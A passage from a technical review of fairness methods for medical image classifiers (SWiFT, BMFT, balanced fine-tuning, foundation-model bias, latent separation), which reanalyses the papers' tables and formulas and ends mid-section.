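Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability that image $i$ is positive, and $N_p$ and $N_n$ are the numbers of positive and negative images. In the earlier balanced set of 40 patients with melanoma and 360 without, each patient with melanoma gets a weight of 0.9 and each healthy patient 0.1, so each class has a total weight of 36. Since the groups are also equal, each of the four cells carries a quarter of the weight, as in deep feature reweighting, but without discarding any healthy patients.

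The fairness term stands in for the equalised odds gap. The true gap depends on how many scores pass a cut-off, and a tiny change to a weight usually moves no image across it, so the count gives training no direction to follow. SWiFT instead compares average log-probabilities, which change smoothly:

$$\mathcal{B}=\left|\,\overline{\log p}_{\,y=1,\,a=0}-\overline{\log p}_{\,y=1,\,a=1}\right|+\left|\,\overline{\log p}_{\,y=0,\,a=0}-\overline{\log p}_{\,y=0,\,a=1}\right|$$

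The bars denote averages over the images in one cell, and $a$ is the patient's group. Because the term uses a logarithm, the choice of positive class strongly affects which gaps count most in training. Suppose every melanoma patient scores 0.80 for melanoma in one group and 0.60 in the other, while healthy patients score 0.10 and 0.15. With melanoma as the positive class, the two parts of the term are $\ln(0.80/0.60) = 0.29$ and $\ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.41$, so the 5-point difference among healthy patients outweighs the 20-point difference among those with cancer. Yan and colleagues code melanoma as the negative class, which reverses the order. The probabilities of "not melanoma" are 0.20 and 0.40 for the patients with cancer and 0.90 and 0.85 for the healthy ones, so the two parts become 0.69 and 0.06.

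SWiFT next scores the importance of each weight $\theta_i$ by how steeply each quantity changes with it:

$$I_i^{\text{pred}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{WBCE}}}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad I_i^{\text{bias}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{B}}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^{2}\right]$$

These are the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, far too many to compute for a network of this size. For a loss that comes from a probability model, the Fisher information approximates the curvature of the loss near its minimum, which indicates how much changing the weight would raise the loss. The fairness term does not come from a probability model, so $I_i^{\text{bias}}$ is better read as a measure of sensitivity, which is high if small changes to the weight widen or narrow the gap.

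The ratio of the two scores gives each weight a mask value between 0 and 1:

$$M_i=\tanh\left(\frac{\text{Norm}(I_i^{\text{bias}})}{\text{Norm}(I_i^{\text{pred}})}\right)$$

"Norm" rescales the scores within each layer to run from 0 to 1. The mask value is 0.10 for a ratio of 0.1, 0.76 for a ratio of 1 and 0.96 for a ratio of 2. A weight that matters equally for the diagnosis and the gap therefore changes by about three quarters of its normal amount. The mask sharply limits changes only to weights that matter several times more for the diagnosis than for the gap.

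Training then proceeds in two steps, both with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{WBCE}}+(1-\beta)\,\mathcal{B}$$

1. **Extractor.** The head stays fixed and $\beta$ is close to 0, so the fairness term dominates. SWiFT multiplies the gradient of each weight by its mask value, $g_i' = M_i\,g_i$.
2. **Head.** SWiFT sets to zero every weight in the head whose mask value is at or above the head's average, and leaves the others as they were. It then trains the whole head with the extractor fixed and $\beta$ close to 1, so that the diagnostic loss dominates.

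The partial reset helps move the head away from its old, biased combination of features. Without it, a head that already fits its features well converges quickly, often before its weights have changed much. Resetting the whole head would discard useful weights that a short fine-tuning run might not recover.

Whether the mask slows changes to a weight depends on the training algorithm. Yan and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent for the skin images, where a mask value of 0.2 cuts each update to a fifth of its size. For chest X-rays they used Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a constant factor in the gradient cancels out almost entirely. If the code applies the mask as the formula describes, the mask would have had little effect on the X-ray models, and any gains there must have come from the fairness term, the two steps and the reset.

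### Results for skin tone

The main comparison starts with a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, trained on ISIC. The balanced set also comes from ISIC, and the test images come from Fitzpatrick-17k and DDI. Each figure is the average of five runs, each holding out a different fifth of ISIC.

| Correction | Fitzpatrick-17k: AUC | Fitzpatrick-17k: EOdds | DDI: AUC | DDI: EOdds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
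| None (source model) | 0.586 | 0.159 | 0.601 | 0.113 |
| Balance-only fine-tuning | 0.586 | 0.160 | 0.592 | 0.141 |
| Fairness term, unbalanced set, all weights | 0.589 | 0.131 | 0.587 | 0.126 |
| Fairness term, balanced set, all weights | 0.587 | 0.123 | 0.580 | 0.128 |
| Last layer only | 0.571 | 0.113 | 0.590 | 0.088 |
| BMFT | 0.651 | 0.114 | 0.610 | 0.094 |
| SWiFT | 0.668 | 0.096 | 0.625 | 0.064 |

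Balance-only fine-tuning did not reduce the gap on Fitzpatrick-17k. On DDI the gap rose by 0.028, but the standard deviation across runs was 0.022 to 0.025, so this is weak evidence of harm. SWiFT cut the gap by 40% on Fitzpatrick-17k and 43% on DDI. One sentence in the paper reports reductions of 36.1% in SPD and 37.6% in EOdds on Fitzpatrick-17k. According to the tables, both figures are SPD reductions, one for each test set, so the sentence understates the improvement in EOdds.

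The results support the view that balance alone can fail, but they provide less evidence about why. On Fitzpatrick-17k, balance-only fine-tuning left the AUC, the SPD and the EOdds almost unchanged, which suggests that it barely changed the model. Twenty epochs on about 3,600 images amount to roughly 560 updates, compared with about 71,000 in the original training. The original learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.0001. If fine-tuning used the same rate, the network may have kept its false links because its weights hardly changed, and a higher rate might have removed them.

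Refitting only the last layer achieved most of SWiFT's improvement in EOdds. The two methods differed in EOdds by 0.017 on Fitzpatrick-17k and 0.024 on DDI, less than the standard deviation of SWiFT's own results (0.026 and 0.036). The difference in AUC was much clearer, with SWiFT scoring 0.097 higher on Fitzpatrick-17k and 0.035 higher on DDI. Steering the earlier layers therefore mainly improved diagnosis, while EOdds stayed similar.

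The corrected model is still poor, however, with an AUC of only 0.668 on Fitzpatrick-17k. The choice of network also mattered more than the correction on that test set. An uncorrected EfficientNet-B3, trained on the same images, had an EOdds of 0.047 there, half that of the ResNet-50 after SWiFT, and an AUC of 0.625. Its EOdds on DDI was 0.101. SWiFT reduced the EfficientNet-B3's EOdds to 0.019 on Fitzpatrick-17k and 0.025 on DDI. Balance-only fine-tuning again failed to help, with values of 0.053 and 0.121.

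Yan and colleagues also tried six skin types instead of two groups, applying the fairness term only to the types with the highest and lowest AUC. The AUC gap between those two types fell from 0.048 to 0.030, but the overall AUC rose only from 0.586 to 0.599, far below the 0.668 they obtained with two groups.

### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers changed or removed one component at a time and tested each version on Fitzpatrick-17k.

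| Version | AUC | EOdds |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 0.586 | 0.159 |
| Full SWiFT | 0.668 | 0.096 |
| Random mask values between 0 and 1 | 0.615 | 0.128 |
| Hard mask: each weight either trains or stays fixed | 0.622 | 0.102 |
| Extractor step only | 0.605 | 0.125 |
| Head step only | 0.586 | 0.146 |
| No reset of the head | 0.608 | 0.103 |
| Full reset of the head | 0.619 | 0.105 |

A random mask achieved half of SWiFT's improvement in EOdds and about a third of its improvement in AUC. Careful selection of weights therefore accounts for at most half the fairness gain on this test, and the rest comes from the fairness term and the two-step procedure. The hard mask and both alternative resets came within 0.01 of SWiFT's EOdds, which is less than the variation between runs. Their AUCs were 0.046 to 0.060 lower, so the soft mask and the partial reset seem to help mainly with diagnosis.

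The two steps depend on each other. Together they raised the AUC by 0.082, while the extractor step alone raised it by 0.019 and the head step alone did not raise it. Yan and colleagues write that each step alone still outperforms the source model. This is true of the extractor step, but the head step improved only the EOdds and slightly raised the SPD, from 0.144 to 0.146.

The earlier BMFT paper also tested a simpler method, which retrained only the shallow layers and used no importance scores. Xue and colleagues tried this because their mask had mostly selected weights in the shallow convolutional layers, which respond to simple patterns such as colours and edges, and in the layers that rescale features between them. On DDI, it gave an EOdds of 0.095 and an AUC of 0.670, compared with 0.075 and 0.736 for BMFT and 0.119 and 0.581 for a random mask. Choosing the layers by hand therefore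 achieved more than half of the computed mask's improvement over a random one. SWiFT's mask also favoured early and middle layers for skin tone, but deep layers for age on chest X-rays, so a fixed choice of layers would probably not suit every task.

### BMFT's first results and the rerun

BMFT works much like SWiFT but more coarsely. It ranks the weights by the ratio of bias importance to prediction importance, trains the top half and freezes the rest. This "impair" step uses only the fairness term as its loss. That term covers only the true positive gap and uses plain probabilities instead of logarithms. In the "repair" step, BMFT resets the entire last layer to zero and trains it with the diagnostic loss plus a small fairness term.

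Xue and colleagues reported that BMFT reduced the EOdds of the ResNet-50 on Fitzpatrick-17k by 97%, from 0.1745 to 0.0055, but they gave no error bars. When the group reran BMFT with five different splits of the data for the SWiFT paper, the EOdds fell by 28%, from 0.159 to 0.114. On DDI, the reduction shrank from 41% to 17%.

The accuracy figures suggest an explanation. Of the 16,576 Fitzpatrick-17k images in the first study, 87.0% showed benign lesions. A model that called every lesion benign would therefore have an accuracy of 0.870 and no gap between groups. The closer BMFT came to that accuracy, the smaller its gap tended to be.

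| Network | EOdds before | EOdds after BMFT | Accuracy after BMFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.1414 | 0.0121 | 0.862 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.1098 | 0.0033 | 0.865 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1745 | 0.0055 | 0.865 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.1396 | 0.0666 | 0.829 |

The corrected ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.637. If the scores for benign and malignant lesions follow bell curves of equal width, a model with that AUC can reach an accuracy of 0.865 only at a cut-off so strict that it detects about 4% of the malignant lesions. The gap would then be near zero because the model missed almost every cancer in both groups. In the rerun, the share of positive results still differed by 0.119 between groups after BMFT, which could not happen if the model gave nearly everyone the same result. The rerun is therefore the better guide to what BMFT can do. In it, AUC on Fitzpatrick-17k also rose from 0.586 to 0.651.

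Other differences between the studies may have contributed. The first study took its balanced set from a single year of the ISIC challenge, whereas the rerun drew from a random fifth of the pooled images. The number of epochs and the training settings also differed.

The two papers disagree about which biases are easiest to remove. Xue and colleagues conclude that weak biases are easier, because the core and bias features are less mixed. They cite the smartphone pictures of PAD-UFES-20, where the source model had a smaller gap for sex than for skin tone. But in their own ResNet-50 results, both gaps grew after BMFT, from 0.017 to 0.037 for sex and from 0.041 to 0.066 for skin tone.

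Yan and colleagues conclude the opposite, that strong biases are easier to identify and correct. They report that SWiFT reduced EOdds on CheXpert by 45.9% for age, the stronger bias, and by 23.1% for sex. But those percentages match the SPD columns of their table. The EOdds columns give reductions of 51% for age and 46% for sex, and the initial gap for sex was only 0.013. Neither paper's figures settle whether strong biases are easier to correct.

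### Bias inherited from pre-training

The Edinburgh experiments correct a classifier already trained for its task. Many developers now start instead from a foundation model, a network pre-trained on a very large collection of images, often without diagnostic labels, and fine-tune it for a particular task. Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2025) write in *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* that such models need fewer labelled images and could improve fairness. But if the effects of a skew in the pre-training images persist after fine-tuning, a balanced fine-tuning set may not be enough for these models either.

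Experiments on everyday photographs have given mixed results. Salman, Jain and colleagues (*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, 2022) found that biases of the source model can persist even when the new dataset does not contain them. Wang and Russakovsky (*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, 2023) found that fine-tuning can usually overwrite them. They trained one network to tell men from women and three control networks to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They fine-tuned each network on 1,024 images for 11 other facial attributes and measured the difference in false positive rates between women and men. For seven of the 11 attributes, the network trained on gender was no more biased than the controls.

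For the other four attributes, it was more biased. This was more likely when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning images or was harder to recognise than gender. The difference disappeared with more images, at around 512 for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Changing the mix of images also helped. In one case, weakening the link between gender and the attribute (a share of 30% instead of 20%) almost halved the bias without reducing performance.

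Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to frozen layers, because they trained every layer while some of the earlier experiments kept part of the network fixed. Their result is also hard to reconcile with Yan and colleagues' finding that balance-only fine-tuning of all weights does nothing. One difference is that Yan and colleagues' source model had already learned the diagnostic task together with any false links, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's had learned only to recognise gender. Another is the learning rate. Wang and Russakovsky tried five values for each setting, and the lowest was ten times the rate at which Yan and colleagues trained their source model. This adds to the suspicion that the balance-only model's weights changed too little in the SWiFT comparison.

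In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined a model pre-trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. They matched patient groups for age and disease, then compared the distributions of the model's main features between pairs of groups. The distributions differed significantly in 10 of 12 comparisons by sex and race, compared with 4 of 12 for an ordinary network trained on CheXpert. They then trained three classifiers on the features. In detecting fluid around the lungs, the classifiers scored 10.7 to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average over all groups, on a measure that combines true and false positive rates. Adding more layers to the classifier did not solve the problem. The model's owner provides only its features, not its weights, so no method that changes the feature extractor,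 including SWiFT, could correct it.

In *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?*, Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023) tested whether balanced fine-tuning helps when all the weights can change. They fine-tuned six foundation models on CheXpert to recognise 14 findings and measured the difference in AUC between the best- and worst-served groups. Models pre-trained on chest X-rays had a higher overall AUC but larger gaps than models pre-trained on everyday photographs. The researchers then cut the fine-tuning set until White, Asian and Black patients had equal numbers of images. Going by the racial mix of CheXpert, this would have left roughly 16,000 of the 76,205 images.

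After balanced fine-tuning, all the foundation models had smaller racial gaps than a network trained from random weights on the same balanced images. Before it, some of the models pre-trained on X-rays had larger gaps than such a network. The models pre-trained on photographs still had smaller gaps than those pre-trained on X-rays in most cases. Khan and colleagues conclude that balanced fine-tuning helps but cannot completely remove the bias from pre-training.

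However, Khan and colleagues' balanced set was less fully balanced than the one Yan and colleagues use. It had equal numbers of patients from each racial group, but the researchers do not describe equalising the share of diseased patients, and several diseases were most common among Black patients. As the two-feature example showed, equal group sizes leave a link between group and diagnosis in place, so some of the remaining gap could come from the fine-tuning data. The racial gap also differed little between the two kinds of pre-training. When Khan and colleagues combined the predictions of several models, it was 2.94 AUC points for models pre-trained on photographs and 3.12 for those pre-trained on medical images. The sex gap differed more, at 0.78 and 1.39 points.

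A later comparison did not reproduce the pattern. *Foundation Models Fail to Close* (2025) reports that two chest X-ray models had gaps similar to, or sometimes smaller than, those of DINOv2, a model pre-trained on general images, though gaps remained in all of them. Using a language model to extract the diagnoses from the radiology reports reduced the gaps between age groups by 35 to 46%, so some of the apparent inherited bias may come from label errors.

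Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, used an image generator to make two sets of artificial chest CT scans for pre-training. Both sets included scans with and without signs of COVID-19. One set had equal numbers for every combination of sex, age group and diagnosis, and the other copied the skewed mix of the real training data. They pre-trained a classifier on one set or the other and fine-tuned it on between 1% and 100% of the real training scans. They measured performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

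The classifier with skewed pre-training stayed about 0.12 behind no matter how many real scans the researchers used for fine-tuning. With balanced pre-training and only 585 real images, the coefficient was 0.83 on average and 0.52 in the worst-served group, compared with 0.78 and 0.17 for a classifier trained on all 58,499 real images. The researchers seem to have trained the generator on the test images, which may have inflated the advantage over real data. The comparison between the two artificial sets is more reliable because both came from the same generator.

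This is the clearest sign that a skew in pre-training can persist after fine-tuning, but the real scans used for fine-tuning were skewed too, so a balanced fine-tuning set might have removed the difference. The balanced artificial set also had equal numbers of patients with and without COVID-19, so some of its advantage may have come from balancing the diagnoses.

Mixing groups in the fine-tuning set can also worsen performance when the set has few diseased patients. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a chest X-ray foundation model to detect an enlarged heart, using images from patients under 60, patients aged 60 or over, or a mixture. They tested it on patients of all ages and measured average precision, which summarises how many of the patients the model flags have the disease. With 100 positive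 and 5,000 negative images, the mixed set scored 0.538, the younger-only set scored 0.058 higher and the older-only set 0.105 higher. By 500 positive images, neither single-age set had a significant advantage over the mixed set.

The researchers do not identify the cause. The mixed set may have contained a link between age and disease, since the condition affects 6.2% of the older patients in the collection and 0.9% of the younger ones. A set with only one age group largely avoids such a link. The result did not carry over to retinal photographs, where the mixed set matched or outperformed the older-only set. The confidence intervals cover only the choice of test patients, not variation between training runs.

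### Gaps that arise at the cut-off

Recent work on chest X-rays gives reason to doubt that the weights are the right place to intervene. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) fitted 117 chest X-ray classifiers to the fixed features of nine public networks. They compared racial groups within each of two hospitals, using one cut-off for everyone. No classifier had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital. But the false positive rate differed significantly between racial groups for 107 classifiers at one hospital, where the median difference was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other hospital, it differed significantly for 54 classifiers, and the median difference was 6 per 100.

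The researchers repeated the test with 299 more classifiers. Some used networks that they had pre-trained on racially balanced images, and some used a network with random weights, which could not have inherited anything from pre-training. Again, the classifiers ranked patients about equally well within each group, but some groups had higher scores overall, so the same cut-off produced more false alarms for them. A hospital can correct such a shift by changing the cut-off for each group, without retraining. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this remedy, and the absence of a significant difference in AUC does not prove that the classifiers ranked patients equally well in every group, especially the smaller ones.

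This matters for guided fine-tuning because EOdds depends on the cut-off. The same problem may be present in Yan and colleagues' results for six skin types. The source model's AUC was 0.586 over all patients but at least 0.589 within every skin type, so it must have ranked pairs of patients with different skin types less accurately than pairs with the same skin type. This can happen when some groups' scores run higher than others'. Part of SWiFT's improvement may come from bringing those scores into line. Comparing it with a method that sets a separate cut-off for each group would show how much, but none of the nine methods in the SWiFT study does this.

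A network's ability to distinguish the groups also does not reliably predict its performance gaps between them. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, trained several kinds of classifier on the fixed features of one X-ray model. Features from its early layers contained the least information about race, but classifiers trained on them had the largest performance gaps between groups.

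## The view that balance matters only where the model sees the groups as different

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) argue that a group's share of the fine-tuning data matters only if the network represents its patients differently from other patients with the same diagnosis. If melanomas on lighter and darker skin produce similar features, a last layer fitted to one group should also work for the other; otherwise, it needs examples of both. They propose a way to check this with only the source model and some labelled images, so a hospital could find out which groups need balancing before paying for a balanced set.

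They call this difference latent separation. Their hypothesis is about how much a group's results change with its share of the data, not how large the gap is to begin with, so it is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' finding that gaps can be large even when the features contain little information about race.

### Changing one group's share

Alloula and colleagues trained source models for four tasks: telling odd from even handwritten digits in MNIST, which they coloured red or green; detecting fluid around the lungs in MIMIC-CXR; detecting malignant lesions in HAM10000, a collection of dermoscope images; and detecting toxic comments in Civil Comments. They divided the data by an attribute, such as sex or the angle of the X-ray, and built eleven fine-tuning sets of equal size, with one group's share rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They fine-tuned three source models on three random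 samples of each mix, for nine runs per mix.

For each group, they fitted a straight line to balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) as the group's share rose from 0 to 100%. The slope is the gain from having only that group's images instead of none. With a slope of 0.10, raising a group's share from 10% to 50% would improve its balanced accuracy by about 4 points, and the other group would lose about as much if its slope were the same.

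The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. The table gives some of them in percentage points, averaged over the two groups.

| Collection | Groups | Last layer only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Under 60 / over 60 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Women / men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | White / non-White | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Side view / frontal view | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Portable / fixed scanner | 1.4 | 2.6 |
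| HAM10000 | Men / women | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| HAM10000 | Under 50 / over 50 | −1.1 | 4.9 |
| HAM10000 | Source of the images | 2.0 | 12.9 |
| HAM10000 | Random split | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Civil Comments | Sexual orientation mentioned or not | 0.0 | 9.4 |

Alloula and colleagues describe the MIMIC-CXR model as equally accurate on older patients whether or not it was fine-tuned on them. The difference in the table is 0.9 points, which is at most a small effect. This fits Yan and colleagues' results for age on chest X-rays, where balance alone also did little. In HAM10000, by contrast, leaving out one image source lowered accuracy on images from that source by almost 10%.

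Demographic differences can matter as well as technical ones. When fine-tuning could change all the weights, sex and age each made a difference of about 5 points on skin lesions, compared with 1 point for a random split. The experiments did not cover skin tone. When only the last layer could change, no slope in the table exceeded 2 points, so a hospital that uses last-layer retraining should expect little from changing a group's share alone.

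A linear fit also understates the effect of group shares near the extremes. Between 0 and 10%, and between 90 and 100%, each extra image affected the loss about twice as much as average. The first images of a missing group therefore help the most, and a dataset can be far from balanced and still bring much of the gain. Group shares also mattered slightly more when the researchers repeated the X-ray experiments with smaller fine-tuning sets.

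The study's design limits what it can show about fairness in two ways. First, balanced accuracy can stay the same when a group's errors change. If a group's sensitivity rises from 0.70 to 0.80 while its specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.70, its balanced accuracy stays at 0.75, but its equalised odds gap with another group may change a lot. Second, the researchers did not equalise the share of diseased patients between groups. In MIMIC-CXR, 16% of the younger patients had fluid around the lungs, compared with 28% of the older ones, so even an equal mix of ages contained a link between age and disease.

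### Three other explanations

Developers often assume that a group will benefit from more data if it was rare in the original training set, if the source model performs badly on it, or if it has an uneven mix of positive and negative cases. Alloula and colleagues tested these assumptions by correlating each factor with how much the group's loss changed as its share of the data rose. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation.

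| Explanation | MIMIC-CXR | HAM10000 | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare in the original data | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Badly served by the source model | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Lopsided mix of cases | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

None of the usual explanations worked for skin lesions, but poor performance was a significant predictor in the other two collections. In Civil Comments, it did as well as latent separation did in any collection when the researchers trained all the weights. Each correlation rests on only 10 to 22 groups, which come in pairs that share an attribute. The evidence shows that the usual explanations are unreliable, but they may still hold in some cases.

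The coloured digits provide a cleaner test. Telling odd digits from even ones requires some information about which digit is shown but none about its colour, so the network's features should differ between low and high digits and hardly at all between red and green ones. The measured separation was 0.17 for low and high digits, about twice the value for the colours. As predicted, accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply when the fine-tuning set contained few of them, while the share of red or green digits made almost no difference. The researchers had made the groups equally common and equally divided between odd and even, with equal accuracy at the start, so none of the three other explanations could account for the result.

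### What the theorem guarantees

Alloula and colleagues measure latent separation by the total variation distance. For two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$, this is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of outcomes $S$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{S}\,|\mu(S)-\nu(S)|$$

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose a network's features sort melanomas into three types, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% on lighter skin and 40%, 30% and 30% on darker skin. The distance is then 0.10. If both groups are equally common, someone who saw only the type could guess the patient's group correctly at most 55% of the time.

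Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on this distance between the two groups' features, among patients with the disease and among those without it. The theorem compares two last layers fitted to the same features, perhaps on different mixes of patients. If their balanced accuracies are $\text{Acc}'$ and $\text{Acc}''$ overall, and $\text{Acc}'_a$ and $\text{Acc}''_a$ in group $a$, then

$$|\text{Acc}'_a-\text{Acc}''_a|\le 2\varepsilon+|\text{Acc}'-\text{Acc}''|$$

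In the proof, a last layer divides the space of possible features into two regions, one for each diagnosis. If the groups' features are nearly alike, the share of one group's diseased patients who fall in the "disease" region is within $\varepsilon$ of the share for all diseased patients. The same is true of healthy patients and the "healthy" region. A group's accuracy is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the overall accuracy for either last layer, so switching from one to the other can change the group's accuracy by at most $2\varepsilon$ plus the change in overall accuracy. In the three real datasets, overall accuracy barely changed between mixes, with a standard deviation of 0.001 or 0.002, so $2\varepsilon$ makes up nearly all of this limit.

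The theorem gives an upper bound on the effect of changing the mix. When $\varepsilon$ is large, the bound is too loose to show whether the actual effect is large or small. The theorem also assumes fixed features, so it does not cover fine-tuning that changes the earlier layers, as SWiFT does.

The theorem can also never show that balancing is pointless for a model with a large gap in error rates, which limits its use in correcting bias. By the definition of the distance, neither the groups' sensitivities nor their false positive rates can differ by more than $\varepsilon$. The classifier in the earlier example found 80% of melanomas on lighter skin and 60% on darker skin, so its $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.20, and the theorem allows the accuracy in a group to change by 40 points or more. The bound is tightest for groups that the model already treats alike.

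Measuring $\varepsilon$ is also difficult. Alloula and colleagues estimated the distance for each feature separately and averaged the results, which can give a value far below the true one. If two features always agree in one group and always disagree in the other, each feature on its own may look the same in both groups, yet the pair identifies the group perfectly. Small samples raise the estimate, because random scatter looks like separation. The HAM10000 test set had only 1,000 images, 175 of them malignant, and even random splits had an estimated distance above 0.25. This puts the ceiling for every group above 0.5, which is too high to support any conclusion about skin lesions. Most of the ceilings in the other collections were between 0 and 0.25, but because the distances were averaged in this way, the true ceilings could be higher.

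### Using separation to choose what to balance

The measure can still be useful for ranking attributes. In all three real datasets, groups with greater latent separation were more sensitive to their share of the fine-tuning data. This correlation remained when the researchers trained all the weights or started from scratch, ranging from 0.33 to 0.93. Separation stayed roughly constant during full fine-tuning, whatever the data mix, so measuring it on the source model can be informative before anyone collects new images.

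Alloula and colleagues tried this on two foundation models for radiology, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each pre-trained on more than a million images. They fitted a classification layer to the features of 16,000 MIMIC-CXR images. In both models, the features differed most between groups defined by how the X-ray was taken, followed by age, ethnicity and gender. The researchers predicted that balancing would matter in the same order. Balancing by view or by type of scanner raised accuracy in those groups by 2 to 3 points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. The results were similar when they trained small components added to CheXagent, a common way to adapt large models with little compute.

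A hospital with a limited budget could use such a ranking to decide which images to collect first. However, comparing only white and non-white patients could miss a difference between, say, Black and Asian patients, who are grouped together. Alloula and colleagues also warn that others could misuse their findings to justify not collecting data from marginalised groups.

To test whether separation causes sensitivity or only accompanies it, they added a penalty to the original training on MIMIC-CXR. The penalty pulled together the average features of frontal and side views with the same diagnosis.

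| | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Latent separation | 0.995 | 0.87 |
| Change in group accuracy across mixes | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.794 | 0.737 |

The model became insensitive to the group mix, which supports a causal role for separation. But removing this 1-point effect lowered overall accuracy by almost 6 points. A model that extracts less from the images may respond less to any change in its data, so the accuracy loss could itself explain the result. The separation values are also much higher than those behind most of the ceilings above, which suggests the researchers calculated them differently. The researchers describe the evidence as preliminary.

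### Earlier evidence that more data from a group may not help

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, modelled how a group's error depends on both its own images and everyone else's. With $n_g$ images from group $g$ and $n$ in total, they write the expected error as

$$\sigma_g^2\,n_g^{-p}+\tau_g^2\,n^{-q}+\delta_g$$

The first term shrinks only with data from the group, the second shrinks with any data, and $\delta_g$ is the error that no amount of data removes. If $\sigma_g$ is close to zero, a group's own images help it no more than other images do. If $\gamma_g$ is the group's share of the population, the mix with the lowest average error gives each group a share proportional to $(\gamma_g\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}$. With $p=1$ and equal $\sigma_g$, a group that makes up 20% of patients should supply a third of the images, which is less than the half a balanced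 dataset would require. This mix minimises the average error, not the gap between groups.

The researchers fitted a version of this formula to skin lesion images from ISIC. Only images from their own age group seemed to help patients aged 55 or over, while younger patients benefited from images of both groups. Overall error rose sharply when older patients made up less than 20% of the training set, so the set needed a reasonable share of them but not an exact balance.

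ISIC combines images from several studies, and Rolf and colleagues also removed each study from the training data in turn. Accuracy on a study usually fell when its images were missing, as it did for the image sources in HAM10000. But removing one study, which supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images and contained only benign lesions, raised the AUC on the remaining studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

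The formula does not reliably predict the exact best ratio. When Rolf and colleagues used ten random pilot samples of book reviews to predict the best mix for a larger dataset, the recommended share for one genre ranged from nearly zero to 82%. Alloula and colleagues found the fits similarly unstable, particularly for groups whose share of the data hardly affected their results. They advise using separation to decide whether balance matters at all, not to set a precise ratio.

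A network can even perform better on a group's medical images when its training set contains none of that group's members. Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, trained networks to outline abdominal organs in CT scans of only men or only women, then measured the overlap between each network's outline and a reference outline. In the AMOS dataset, the overlap for women's left kidneys was 1.25% higher after training on men than after training on women. In the TotalSegmentator dataset, however, the overlap for men's kidneys was about 6% lower after training on women than after training on men.

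The researchers suggest that the network learned more from the men's scans because they were more varied. In TotalSegmentator, the standard deviation of kidney volume was 80 mL for men and 69 mL for women. Latent separation cannot explain this one-sided effect, because the distance between the groups is the same in both directions. The average slopes that Alloula and colleagues report would also hide the effect. A hospital may therefore need to check how varied each group's images are, as well as how far apart the groups lie.

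Weng and colleagues varied the share of women in chest X-ray training sets between 0, 50 and 100%. For most combinations of disease and dataset, the sex with more training images did not always do better, as it should have if representation alone caused the gaps. They also trained pneumothorax classifiers on each of two datasets and tested them on both. A large gap between men and women appeared only on the NIH test images, whichever dataset the classifier was trained on. Adding women to the training set would not fix a gap caused by the test images or their labels. For some diseases, though, the share of women in the training set strongly affected the results.

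The pattern can differ between attributes within one set of images. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, built training sets from ISIC with controlled mixes of sex and age. Gaps between men and women mostly followed the mix, but younger patients always had the best results, even when the training set was skewed towards older ones. Older patients may still have gained from more data, because a group's results can improve as its share grows and remain worse than those of other groups, for example if its lesions are harder to classify.

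Comparisons that do not vary the training data are harder to interpret. *FairLLaVA* (2026), a study of models that write chest X-ray reports, found that results on MIMIC-CXR were almost always best for Black patients, although the data contained more than twice as many white patients. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found the opposite pattern for age: in three collections, a classifier did best on patients aged 40 to 64 and worse on younger and older patients, who were scarcer in its training data. The groups may also differ in how hard their X-rays are to read, so neither result shows what would happen if the mix of patients in the training data changed.

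### When balancing removes a false link

Most of these experiments change how many images a group supplies. A false link between group and diagnosis is a different problem, and Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, work out when balancing can remove it. They study joint balancing, which reweights the data until the attribute $Z$ and the diagnosis $Y$ are independent:

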